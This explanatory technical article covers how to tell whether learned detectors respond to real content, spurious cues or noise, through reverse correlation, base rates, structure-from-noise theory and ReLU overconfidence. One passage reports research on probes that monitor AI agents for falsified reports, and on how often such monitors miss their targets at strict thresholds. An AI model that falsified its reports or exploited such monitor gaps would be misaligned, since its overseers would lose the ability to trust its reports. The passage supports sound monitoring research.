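# How to tell whether a learned detector responds to real content or to noise

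## What it means for a detector to respond to content or to noise

A learned detector is a function, fitted to data, that takes an input such as a photograph or a passage of text and returns a score meant to show whether a particular thing is present. Engineers build detectors for faces in photographs, tumours in scans and deception by language models, and researchers who study neural networks also treat individual parts of those networks as detectors. A high score does not prove that the thing is present, because the detector may be responding to something that usually accompanies it or to a random pattern that happens to match what it learned.

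Face detectors can report faces in random noise. In *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Hamilton, Stent and colleagues further trained RetinaFace, a strong neural face detector, on several collections of faces and ran the resulting detectors on 5,000 images of filtered random noise. The detectors found faces even though no image contained one, most often in noise of medium coarseness. Fourteen people who counted faces in noise made the same way also found the most at medium coarseness.

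Changing one aspect of the input and checking whether the score changes helps show why a detector fired. The score alone does not show this, because content and noise can produce the same number. Looking harder at the static does not help much either, because people also see patterns in noise. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which observers who had been led to expect faces or letters reported them on about a third of pure-noise images.

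Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) did this in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* with photographs of objects that look like faces, such as electrical outlets. They had vision models label the face-like region of each photograph as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other, and then label three controls from the same photograph: the region with its tiles shuffled, a crop of the background, and a flat patch of the region's average colour. The table gives the share of 400 images that each model labelled "human". Annotators had judged all of these faces to be something other than human.

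| Model | Face-like region | Tiles shuffled | Background | Flat colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 59.0% | 51.5% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 86.0% | 28.2% | 31.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL give similar results on the face-like regions, and both labelled every photograph of a real face "human". Only the controls distinguish them. LLaVA-1.5 gives the label less often as the arrangement of eyes and mouth disappears, whereas Qwen2-VL gives it most reliably when there is nothing to see. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen2-VL describe 20 flat patches, it described a person every time. The prompt is part of the detector in such models, and even LLaVA-1.5's better performance depends on it. Under a wording that mentioned a possible face-like pattern, LLaVA-1.5 labelled 96% of the regions and nearly all of the controls "human".

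The matching experiment for the patch of static is to draw fresh static with the same grain. If the detector fires on nearly all of it, the detector is responding to the grain. If it fires on one patch in thousands, and stops when the blobs in that patch change places, it is responding to a chance arrangement of blobs.

### Scores, thresholds and templates

A detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ and fires when $s(x) \geq t$, where $t$ is a chosen threshold. The content is what the detector is meant to find. The detection rate is how often the detector fires on inputs that contain the content, and the false positive rate is how often it fires on inputs that don't. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

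The simplest detector is linear. It computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the input, and $b$ is a constant. Among all inputs of the same overall strength, the one proportional to $w$ scores highest, so $w$ is the detector's template, the pattern it responds to most. A deep network may not have a single template, but the idea still applies. Psychophysicists, who study perception by experiment, also use "template" for the internal pattern that a person compares noise with. A blank input scores $b$, so if $b$ is above the threshold, the detector fires on it. This is one reason to include a flat patch among the controls.

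An image classifier returns one score per class, and each output is a detector for its class. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) extends the idea to any part of a network that produces a single number for each input, including a single neuron. It counts that part as firing when its activation is in the highest few per cent, and as not firing otherwise.

Training labels define what a classifier is meant to detect, but a person has to guess afterwards what a neuron detects. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Someone who looks only at the images that make it fire will find that "animal" describes them all as well as "pet" does. If they choose "animal", the neuron will seem to have missed the bear, when in fact their description is wrong.

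A linear probe is a linear detector whose input is a network's internal activations instead of pixels or words. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name. Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier on the activations of one layer at a time to predict the correct label ("Lion or no lion?" in their example), without letting the probe alter the network. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

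Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply detectors without labels. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad z = f(W x + c).$$

Here the $d_j$ are learned directions, $W$ and $c$ are learned weights and offsets, and $f$ sets most of the $z_j$ to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active terms. Each direction and its coefficient together form a latent, which fires when $z_j$ is above zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the SAEs for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept, and *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tests latents as "concept detectors" on that basis. As with neurons,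 people name the latents after training.

### Four causes of firing

A face detector may fire because a whole face is present, or because part of one is, such as a pair of eyes. It may also fire on a spurious cue, which is something other than a face, such as a shirt collar, that appeared with faces in the training data and raises the score. Or it may fire on random structure that contains neither a face nor a cue for one, which is called noise-induced activation. These categories are clear for typical cases but hard to apply to borderline ones.

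There is no sharp line between responding to content and responding to part of it. Viola and Jones, in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), noticed that their detector usually failed when the eyes were covered but usually still found a face when the mouth was covered. Firing on a masked passer-by is correct, because a face is present. If the same detector fired on a strip of photograph showing only eyes and brows, whether that was an error would depend on what the user wanted, and no measurement of the detector could settle it.

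Telling content from a cue is harder. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE latents to human labels for photographs. For "sports ball", the four images that activated the matching latent most strongly all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The latent is responding to the setting if we treat it as a ball detector, but it made no mistake on these images if we treat it as a tennis detector.

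*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a definition that makes part of this precise. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the right answer, beyond what the core part carries, in the training data, and carries none where the detector is put to use:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}.$$

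On this definition, whether a cue is spurious depends on how the detector is used. A tennis court is a decent guide to tennis balls for someone sorting sports photographs, but useless for someone who needs to know whether the ball is in the frame. A looser definition counts anything other than the content as a spurious cue if it raises the score because it was associated with the content in training. An advantage of this definition is that an investigator can apply it without knowing where the detector will be used.

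CLIP ViT-B/32, in the table above, is hard to classify as responding to either a cue or random structure. It labelled 86% of the shuffled regions "human", a far higher share than for the intact ones. Chance arrangements of tiles could not explain a rate that high, so the model must be responding to something the shuffled images share, perhaps the hard edges between tiles. Those edges would count as a cue if they were associated with people in CLIP's training data, but nobody has shown that they were.

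Random structure can also count as content. According to *Understanding Fake Faces* (2018), three points at the corners of an inverted triangle are enough for people to see a face. Static with enough blobs in it will contain such triangles somewhere. Firing on one is an error if the detector is meant to find human faces, but not if it is meant to find face-like arrangements, because the arrangement is there even if it arose by chance. The work of Hamilton and colleagues has this ambiguity because one of the collections they used for further training consisted of illusory faces in objects, and a detector trained on those is meant to fire on things that merely look like faces.

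### Why held-out accuracy does not separate the causes

The standard check on a detector is its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples set aside before training. This guards against memorising, but it does little to identify what the detector responds to, because the held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and share its cues. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) uses the well-known example of a classifier that learns to recognise waterbirds from photographs in which most of them appear against water. If the held-out photographs show the same pattern, a water detector does almost as well as a bird detector, and the difference appears only when a waterbird stands on land. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news collection, concludes that when a crude baseline succeeds, researchers should scrutinise the benchmark before the model.

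The problem is not limited to backgrounds. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that classifiers stayed confident on small photographs with 95% of each image masked, although people could make out nothing in the scattered pixels that remained. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, border pixels alone were enough to train and test a classifier. These patterns hold across the benchmark's training and test images, so a classifier can use them to score well on held-out images. Whether patterns that look like noise can be genuine features is a separate dispute.

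A probe's accuracy is even weaker evidence. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a network whose inputs were generated from two hidden quantities. A linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide, even when its weights were random.

Noise poses a different problem because test sets contain hardly any of it. Even a test set with plenty of static would bound the false positive rate only loosely. If a detector fires on none of $n$ independent inputs without the content, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is about $3/n$. For 10,000 patches of static, that bound is 0.03%, which still allows an average of 300 false detections per million patches.

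### When the content is rare

Suppose a detector scans 1,000,000 windows, small patches cut from images, and 100 of them contain the object. It detects 95% of those, and its false positive rate is 0.1%. It fires on 95 windows with the object and on about 1,000 of the 999,900 without it. So about 9% of its firings are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs has the content, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of firings that are right is

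$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one window in 10,500 for half the firings to be correct. Keeping only the highest scores does not reliably solve this, because a search through so many windows also tends to turn up chance matches with high scores.

Working face detectors have to meet far stricter false-detection rates. Viola and Jones tested theirs on 130 images with 507 faces, scanning between 19 and 75 million windows depending on the step size. At one setting, it found 91.4% of the faces and made 50 false detections, at most one per several hundred thousand windows. About nine in ten of its detections were right. At a looser setting, it found 94.1% of the faces, about 14 more, but made 422 false detections, so barely more than half of its detections were right.

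The same arithmetic applies to detectors that monitor language models, though the numbers are less extreme. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of queries are malicious and considers a detector that catches 90% of them and clears 90% of the rest. Only 44% of the queries that detector flags would be malicious. The AUROC, a common summary of detector quality, hides this problem. It is the probability that a random input with the content scores higher than a random input without it, and it averages over all thresholds, including ones far too loose to use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified reports by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to fire on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs; at 1%, it caught 18.9%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found the same gap in another monitor, which had an AUROC of 0.957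 but caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold certified for 5% false positives.

### Making realistic inputs to order

We can't tell from this arithmetic what caused the false firings. To find out, an investigator needs inputs that differ in only one respect. Klotz and colleagues point out that attributes in real photographs seldom change one at a time, but generative models, which learn to produce samples resembling their training data, can supply inputs that do. A generative model's prior is the distribution of inputs it treats as likely.

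A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mix of real training images and generated ones and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator more often classifies as real. After training, the generator can make images without the discriminator, and a small change to its input numbers usually produces a gradual, plausible change in the image.

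A diffusion model is trained on real images to which engineers have added random noise, from a trace to enough that only static remains. The model learns to estimate the added noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure static, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it until a clean picture is left.

### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on why a detector fires.

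| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Theory | How high can random inputs score by chance? |
| Pure-noise inputs | Does the detector fire when neither the content nor a cue is there? |
| Searches for high-scoring inputs | Which inputs, realistic or not, does the detector respond to most? |
| Generative models combined with the detector | Which realistic changes to an image raise or lower the score? |
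| Comparison with detectors that have learned nothing | Would random weights have given results as good? |
| Tests with a known answer | When experimenters plant a cue, does the audit find it? |
| Controlled texts for language models | Does the score follow what a passage means, or its wording and format? |

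## Why detectors fire on noise: the mathematics

Random inputs can score highly for two reasons. Some match the detector's template by chance, and a large enough search will find them. Others lie so far from the training data that the network computes an extreme score. The first effect can be calculated exactly for a linear detector. The second follows from a theorem about a common type of neural network.

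### How high noise scores by chance

Without its constant $b$, a linear detector with a template $w$ of length 1 gives a patch $y$ the score $w \cdot y$. If $y$ is white Gaussian noise, each pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The score then has the same distribution whatever the template looks like, so a face template is no more likely to get a high score on white noise than a random template is.

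The false positive rate at threshold $t$ is therefore $1-\Phi(t/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. At $t = 3\sigma$ this is 0.135%, or one patch in 741. A threshold of about $3.7\sigma$ gives the rate of one in 10,500 from the million-window example.

The highest score in a search rises slowly with the number of patches $N$, roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Among a million independent noise patches, the highest score has an even chance of exceeding $4.8\sigma$. An object that adds $4\sigma$ to the score would usually rank below the top noise patch.

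### What the accepted noise has in common

Split each noise patch into a part along the template and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$y = u\,w + r, \qquad u = w \cdot y, \qquad w \cdot r = 0.$$

In white Gaussian noise, $u$ and $r$ are independent. Only $u$ affects the score, so keeping the patches with $u \geq t$ leaves the distribution of $r$ unchanged, and $r$ still averages to zero. The mean of $u$, however, rises from zero to

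$$E[u \mid u \geq t] = \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(t/\sigma)}{1-\Phi(t/\sigma)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The average accepted patch is thus the template multiplied by this number. At $t = 3\sigma$, $\varphi(3) = 0.00443$ and $1-\Phi(3) = 0.00135$, which gives $3.28\sigma$.

A single accepted patch still looks like static. A 50×50 patch has 2,500 pixels and a total length of about $50\sigma$, of which only about $3.28\sigma$ lies along the template. Averaging $M$ accepted patches keeps the $3.28\sigma$ and shrinks the remainder to about $50\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. If $\lambda$ is the mean accepted score in units of $\sigma$ and $d$ is the number of pixels, the correlation between the average and the template is about

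$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + (d-1)/M}}.$$

The table gives the calculated values for 50×50 patches and a threshold of $3\sigma$. Its last column gives the correlation between two averages made from separate batches of noise.

| Accepted patches | Noise patches searched | Correlation of average with template | Correlation of two separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 741 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
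| 100 | 74,000 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 741,000 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 million | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 74 million | 0.999 | 0.998 |

An investigator can find out what a detector responds to, without access to its weights, by feeding it noise and averaging the patches it accepts. This is a form of reverse correlation, and the average is an estimate of the detector's template. A high threshold discards useful patches. With the same 741,000 noise patches, lowering the threshold to $0.6\sigma$ makes the detector accept about 27% of them and raises the average's correlation with the template from 0.90 to 0.996. The accepted patches typically match the template less well, but there are about 200 times as many of them.

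The same average can mislead someone who thinks the patches contain real objects, because averaging thousands of noisy patches produces a clear picture that looks like what they were searching for. Repeating the analysis on fresh data doesn't expose the mistake, because the same picture comes back (last column). More data makes it sharper. The picture would have appeared whether or not the objects existed, so it is evidence about the detector.

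Averaging the accepted noise can also fail to reveal a nonlinear detector's template. For example, a detector that fires when $|w \cdot y|$ is large accepts noise that resembles either the template $w$ or its negative, $-w$. The two cancel, so the accepted noise averages to zero even though the detector responds to a definite pattern.

### Many templates, and noise with a grain

Detectors used in practice often compare each patch with many templates, such as views of one object from different angles. *Structure from Noise* (Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory, 2026) analyses this case for electron microscopy, where software searches very noisy images for copies of a molecule. The detector in the paper has $L$ distinct templates $x_1, \dots, x_L$, each of length 1, and keeps a patch if its score on any of them reaches $t$, without recording which template matched.

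An analyst then has to sort the accepted patches into groups. In the model that Balanov and colleagues studied, the analyst assumes that every patch is one of $L$ unknown pictures plus Gaussian noise, and chooses the $L$ pictures, called class centres, that make the accepted patches most probable. The analyst does not use the templates at this stage. In white noise, the centres $\hat\mu_\ell$ nevertheless converge to the templates, apart from their order:

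$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{\hat\mu_\ell}{t} = x_\ell .$$

The order of the limits matters. The number of noise patches $N$ grows first, and then the threshold rises. The result also holds for some other kinds of noise with no preferred direction, provided extreme values are rare enough.

This does not follow directly from the calculation for one template, because the accepted patches are noise that passed the threshold, not a picture plus Gaussian noise as the analyst assumes. At low thresholds, the patches accepted for different templates overlap so much that the fitted centres need not match any template. At high thresholds, the patches form distinct clusters, with one fitted centre at each. Balanov and colleagues illustrated this with portraits of ten physicists as templates and 100,000 accepted patches of 50×50 pixels. The centres looked more like the portraits as they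 raised the threshold. An analyst who guesses the wrong number of groups still gets template-like pictures, but some may merge or split.

Real noise is rarely white. Neighbouring pixels tend to rise and fall together, which gives the noise a grain. If the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose entries say how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, then knowing a patch's score $u$ changes the expected patch from zero to

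$$E[y \mid u] = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}\,u .$$

The accepted noise therefore averages to a multiple of $\Sigma w$ instead of $w$. Consider a template on three pixels in a row that responds only to the middle one, $w = (0, 1, 0)$. If each pixel has variance 1 and neighbours have covariance 0.5, then $\Sigma w = (0.5, 1, 0.5)$. The detector ignores the outer pixels, yet they are bright in the average because they tend to be bright when the middle pixel is. Balanov and colleagues proved the corresponding result for many templates. As long as distant parts of the noise are nearly independent, each centre divided by $t$ converges to

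$$v_\ell = \frac{\Sigma x_\ell}{x_\ell^\top \Sigma x_\ell}.$$

An investigator has to undo the effect of $\Sigma$ to recover the template itself. The same problem arises when the random inputs come from a generative model, because the pixels in its images are correlated too.

These are limits, and a real search has a finite number of patches and a finite threshold. For $M$ accepted patches of $d$ pixels, once $M$ and $t$ are large enough, Balanov and colleagues bound the expected error of each centre:

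$$E\,\lVert \hat\mu_\ell - t\,v_\ell \rVert^2 \;\leq\; C_1\frac{d}{M} + \frac{C_2}{t^2}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $d$, $M$ or $t$. Both terms have counterparts in the calculation for a single template. The first term is the noise that averaging has not yet removed. The second term arises because accepted scores average slightly more than $t$, by about $\sigma^2/t$ when $t$ is high. Since the first term depends on $d/M$, small patches need fewer acceptances than large ones to reach a given correlation. In the single-template case with a threshold of $3\sigma$, a 50×50 patch takes 1,000 acceptances to reach a correlation of 0.90, but a 20×20 patch takes only about 160.

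An extreme threshold is less dangerous in practice than the bound alone might suggest. At $5\sigma$, white noise passes a single template about once in 3.5 million patches, so few searches would collect enough false detections to average. Balanov and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted patches that contain only noise. They also discuss the common precaution of blurring the templates beforehand. Their theory implies that the result then converges to the blurred templates, so blurring removes invented fine detail but leaves an invented coarse shape.

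### Aligning noise instead of selecting it

A template can also appear in an average of noise even when no noise is discarded. In the "Einstein from noise" experiment, analysts take images of pure noise, shift each one to where it best matches a template, such as a portrait of Einstein, and average them. The result looks like the portrait. This effect was central to a dispute over a structure published in 2013 for an HIV molecule.

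The cause is again a choice that depends on the noise, in this case the choice of position. A noise image's score averages zero at any fixed position, but its highest score over many positions averages above zero, so the aligned images have a positive mean correlation with the template. If 2,500 positions gave independent scores, the highest would average about $3.5\sigma$. Choosing the position would then favour the template about as strongly as accepting only patches that score above $3\sigma$.

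Alignment reproduces the template less faithfully than selection by a high threshold. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which fixes where its crests fall). Phases largely determine the edges and outlines in a picture. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2026) proves that in white Gaussian noise the phases of the average of the aligned images converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error that falls as $1/M$ for $M$ noise images. The magnitudes converge to positive values that need not be proportional to the template's, so the average has the right outlines but may have the wrong balance between coarse and fine detail. In white noise, selection by a high threshold reproduces both the phases and the magnitudes, up to overall brightness.

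The gap closes for very large images under some conditions. The template's strength must be spread over many waves, and it must not resemble shifted copies of itself. If $X_k$ is the template's $k$-th Fourier component, the phase error of that component is then close to

$$\frac{1}{4\,|X_k|^2\,M \ln d},$$

so the strongest waves settle first. The magnitudes also match the template's, after division by $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln d}$. This is the same slow growth as for the highest score in a search, because alignment picks the highest of $d$ scores.

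The guarantee about phases depends on the type of noise. In simulations with uniform or Poisson noise, the phase error stopped falling when signals were 8 numbers long, but followed the $1/M$ rule when they were 1,024 long. For noise with an arbitrary covariance, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory proved only that the average has a positive correlation with the template. This result is weaker, but the correlation can still mislead anyone who treats resemblance to the template as evidence of real content.

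*Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, November 2026) extended the analysis from shifts to rotations. A Procrustes problem asks which rotation or reflection best fits one set of points to another. Yin and Ling took sets of random points, turned each set to fit a template shape, and averaged the results. The expected average is the template stretched or squashed along its own principal axes. When the template was a Mickey Mouse head of 4,000 points, the head became visible after averaging about 10,000 sets of noise.

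When the data contain a faint real signal of strength $\eta$, the signal changes the expected average only in proportion to $\eta^2$, provided the template has at least as many independent directions as each observation has dimensions. Halving a weak signal therefore cuts its influence to about a quarter, while the template's contribution stays the same. The pure-noise results are thus a fair guide to data with a very weak signal. Using more observations reduces the random variation in the average but does not remove the template's contribution.

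### Confidence far from the training data

Chance matches explain why a few noise patches in a large batch score highly, but not why a classifier might be confident about nearly all of them. A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) applies to the second case. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image classifiers consist of layers of weighted sums with ReLUs between them.

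Such a network computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes and usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost every input $x$, there is a class $k$ for which

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

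Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes the classifier almost certain of some class. This requires only that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slope in any region of the input space, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a match.

The proof has three steps:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off, the network is a plain linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own $V$ and $a$.
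2. Move outwards from the origin through $x$. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. After finitely many crossings, the line enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there.
3. In that last region, each score is $f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

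With two classes and no offsets, a lead of 0.7 gives a confidence of 67%. Multiplying the input by ten within the same region raises the lead to 7 and the confidence to 99.9%, but adds no evidence for the class. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that a larger $\alpha$ is needed to reach the same confidence.

Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so an image cannot be scaled without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. They tested how much this matters on networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Starting from uniform noise, they increased $\alpha$ until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median $\alpha$ needed was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9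 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the scaled images back to the permitted range of brightness. For every network, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. These images are valid inputs, but they are unusual noise because scaling and clipping leave many pixels at full brightness.

The network becomes certain of some class in each direction, but that class need not be the one an investigator cares about. A face detector with two outputs, "face" and "no face", may become certain of "no face" along most directions. The argument also fails for a network that first rescales every input to the same length, because multiplying the input by $\alpha$ then does not change the output.

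### Remedies

Hein and colleagues tried to train networks not to be confident on noise. In their simpler method, CEDA, half of every training batch consists of noise images, and the network learns to give every class the same probability on them. The stronger method, ACET, changes each noise image slightly to make the network as confident as possible, then trains on the changed image. The table gives each network's mean confidence on fresh noise and on noise altered in this way. A network that gives every class the same probability would have a mean confidence of 0.10, or 0.01 for CIFAR-100.

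| Training data | Ordinary: noise | Ordinary: altered noise | CEDA: noise | CEDA: altered noise | ACET: noise | ACET: altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| SVHN | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On three of the four collections, searching near the noise images finds inputs that make CEDA networks almost as confident as untreated ones, even though plain noise training appears completely successful without that search. ACET does much better under the same search, and neither method reduces accuracy much. But an ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies. The scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and did not change on CIFAR-100.

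Guaranteeing low confidence far from the training data requires changing the network's design. Hein and colleagues showed that an older design, the radial basis function network, already behaves this way. Its scores depend on how close the input is to stored training examples and fade to zero with distance, so all classes end up equally probable. Hein and colleagues left open the problem of finding a modern neural network with this property.

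Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, solved it by attaching two density estimates to an ordinary classifier. One, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, estimates how common an input like $x$ is in the training data. The other, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, does the same for a broad collection of unrelated images. With equal weight on the two sources, the combined probability of class $k$ is

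$$\frac{p_k(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \tfrac{1}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Both densities are sums of bell-shaped bumps, and the bumps for unrelated images are wider. Far from all the data, $p_{\text{out}}$ is therefore much larger than $p_{\text{in}}$, and every class gets a probability close to $1/K$, however extreme the classifier's scores are. Meinke and Hein also derived an upper limit on the confidence anywhere within a given distance of an input. Around some images of uniform noise, they certified that no change within that distance would raise the confidence above $1.1/K$. They searched the same neighbourhoods using other detection methods, and every method they could meaningfully assess gave high confidence on at least one collection.

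The bumps are too crude to give useful limits for inputs close to the training images. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) replaces them with a second, small network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input belongs to the task. The output becomes $q(x)\,p_k(x) + (1-q(x))/K$, which cannot exceed $q(x) + (1-q(x))/K$. An upper limit on $q$ therefore limits the confidence, whatever the design of the main classifier. The final layer of the small network has only negative weights, so $q$ falls as the outputs of the units feeding that layer grow. The method prevents certainty far from the data with almost no loss of accuracy.

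Another approach averages predictions over a probability distribution on the network's weights instead of using a single set of weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that even a rough version of this helps. With two classes, the lead of the winning class still grows in proportion to $\alpha$, but so does the uncertainty about that lead. Their ratio levels off, so the confidence levels off below 1, though it can still be high. Later that year, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) introduced an additional source of uncertainty that grows as $\alpha^{3/2}$. This uncertainty grows faster than the lead, so the confidence falls to $1/K$. Engineers can add this source of uncertainty to a network they have already trained.

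Researchers still use both the theorem and the remedies. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several methods for two-class problems and found that all the fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities on unfamiliar data, while two models that estimate uncertainty without a neural network stayed near 0.5. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a system that predicts how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a density estimate inside the network. Its guarantee uses the same fact about straight lines and linear regions to show that, far from the data, the internal representation grows without bound and the estimated density is close to zero. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts Hein and colleagues' result but warns that people often overstate its scope, since it concerns only ReLU networks. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) describes theoretical work on detecting unfamiliar inputs as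 modest compared with the number of proposed techniques, and cites a proof that the problem may not be learnable without further assumptions.

None of these guarantees covers spurious cues. A photograph of an empty tennis court is close to a ball detector's training data, so a method that lowers confidence far from that data will not lower the detector's score on the photograph. Similarly, a digit classifier trained with ACET had a mean confidence of 0.10 on noise but 0.75 on handwritten letters, which are not digits but have similar strokes.

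### How often real noise triggers a real detector

The formula $1-\Phi(t/\sigma)$ gives an exact false positive rate, but only for a linear detector in Gaussian noise of known strength. A deep network has no single template to use in the formula. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory leave a theory of learned detectors to future work, along with the effects of structured backgrounds such as contamination and uneven ice in microscope images. The ReLU theorem covers deep networks but doesn't give a false positive rate. It guarantees that a large enough $\alpha$ exists but doesn't specify its size, so the result may not apply to ordinary noise, where $\alpha = 1$.

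Hein and colleagues tested four ordinary networks on noise made from random pixels and shuffled training images, both blurred and then stretched to full contrast. For each network, the confidence threshold was the level that 95% of genuine test images exceed. The share of noise images that also exceeded it was below 0.1% for MNIST, 33% for SVHN, 82% for CIFAR-10 and 93% for CIFAR-100. The same theorem applies to all four networks, so it could not have predicted which of them would reject the noise. Finding that out requires testing the particular detector on the particular kind of noise.

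## Feeding detectors pure noise

The simplest test of a detector is to run it on inputs that cannot contain what it is meant to find. An investigator generates random noise, measures how often the detector fires, and averages the inputs that made it fire. The firing rate estimates the false positive rate for that kind of noise, and the average estimates the detector's template.

As a control, the experiment needs the average of an equal number of randomly chosen noise patches. If each pixel of white noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, each pixel in an average of $M$ random patches typically differs from zero by $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. For 10,000 patches, that is 1% of $\sigma$. A pattern well above this level must come from the detector's selection of patches.

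### Reverse correlation in people

Psychophysicists used this method long before anyone applied it to neural networks. As Borji and Lin (2020) recount in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Ahumada introduced it to the study of vision in 1996. In a typical experiment, an observer sees thousands of noisy pictures, each containing one of two faint signals, and says which signal is present. Let $\bar n_{sr}$ be the average noise over the trials that contained signal $s$ and drew response $r$. The classification image is

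$$c = (\bar n_{12} + \bar n_{22}) - (\bar n_{11} + \bar n_{21}).$$

Pixels that make the observer more likely to give response 2 get positive values, whichever signal was present. Neurophysiologists use a similar method to study a single cell, averaging the stimuli that come just before it fires.

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed people thousands of patches of pure static and told them that half contained a letter S. When Gosselin and Schyns compared the average of the patches in which people reported an S with the average of the rest, a shape like an S appeared. Since no patch contained an S, the shape could only have come from what the observers were looking for.

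### Reverse correlation in neural networks

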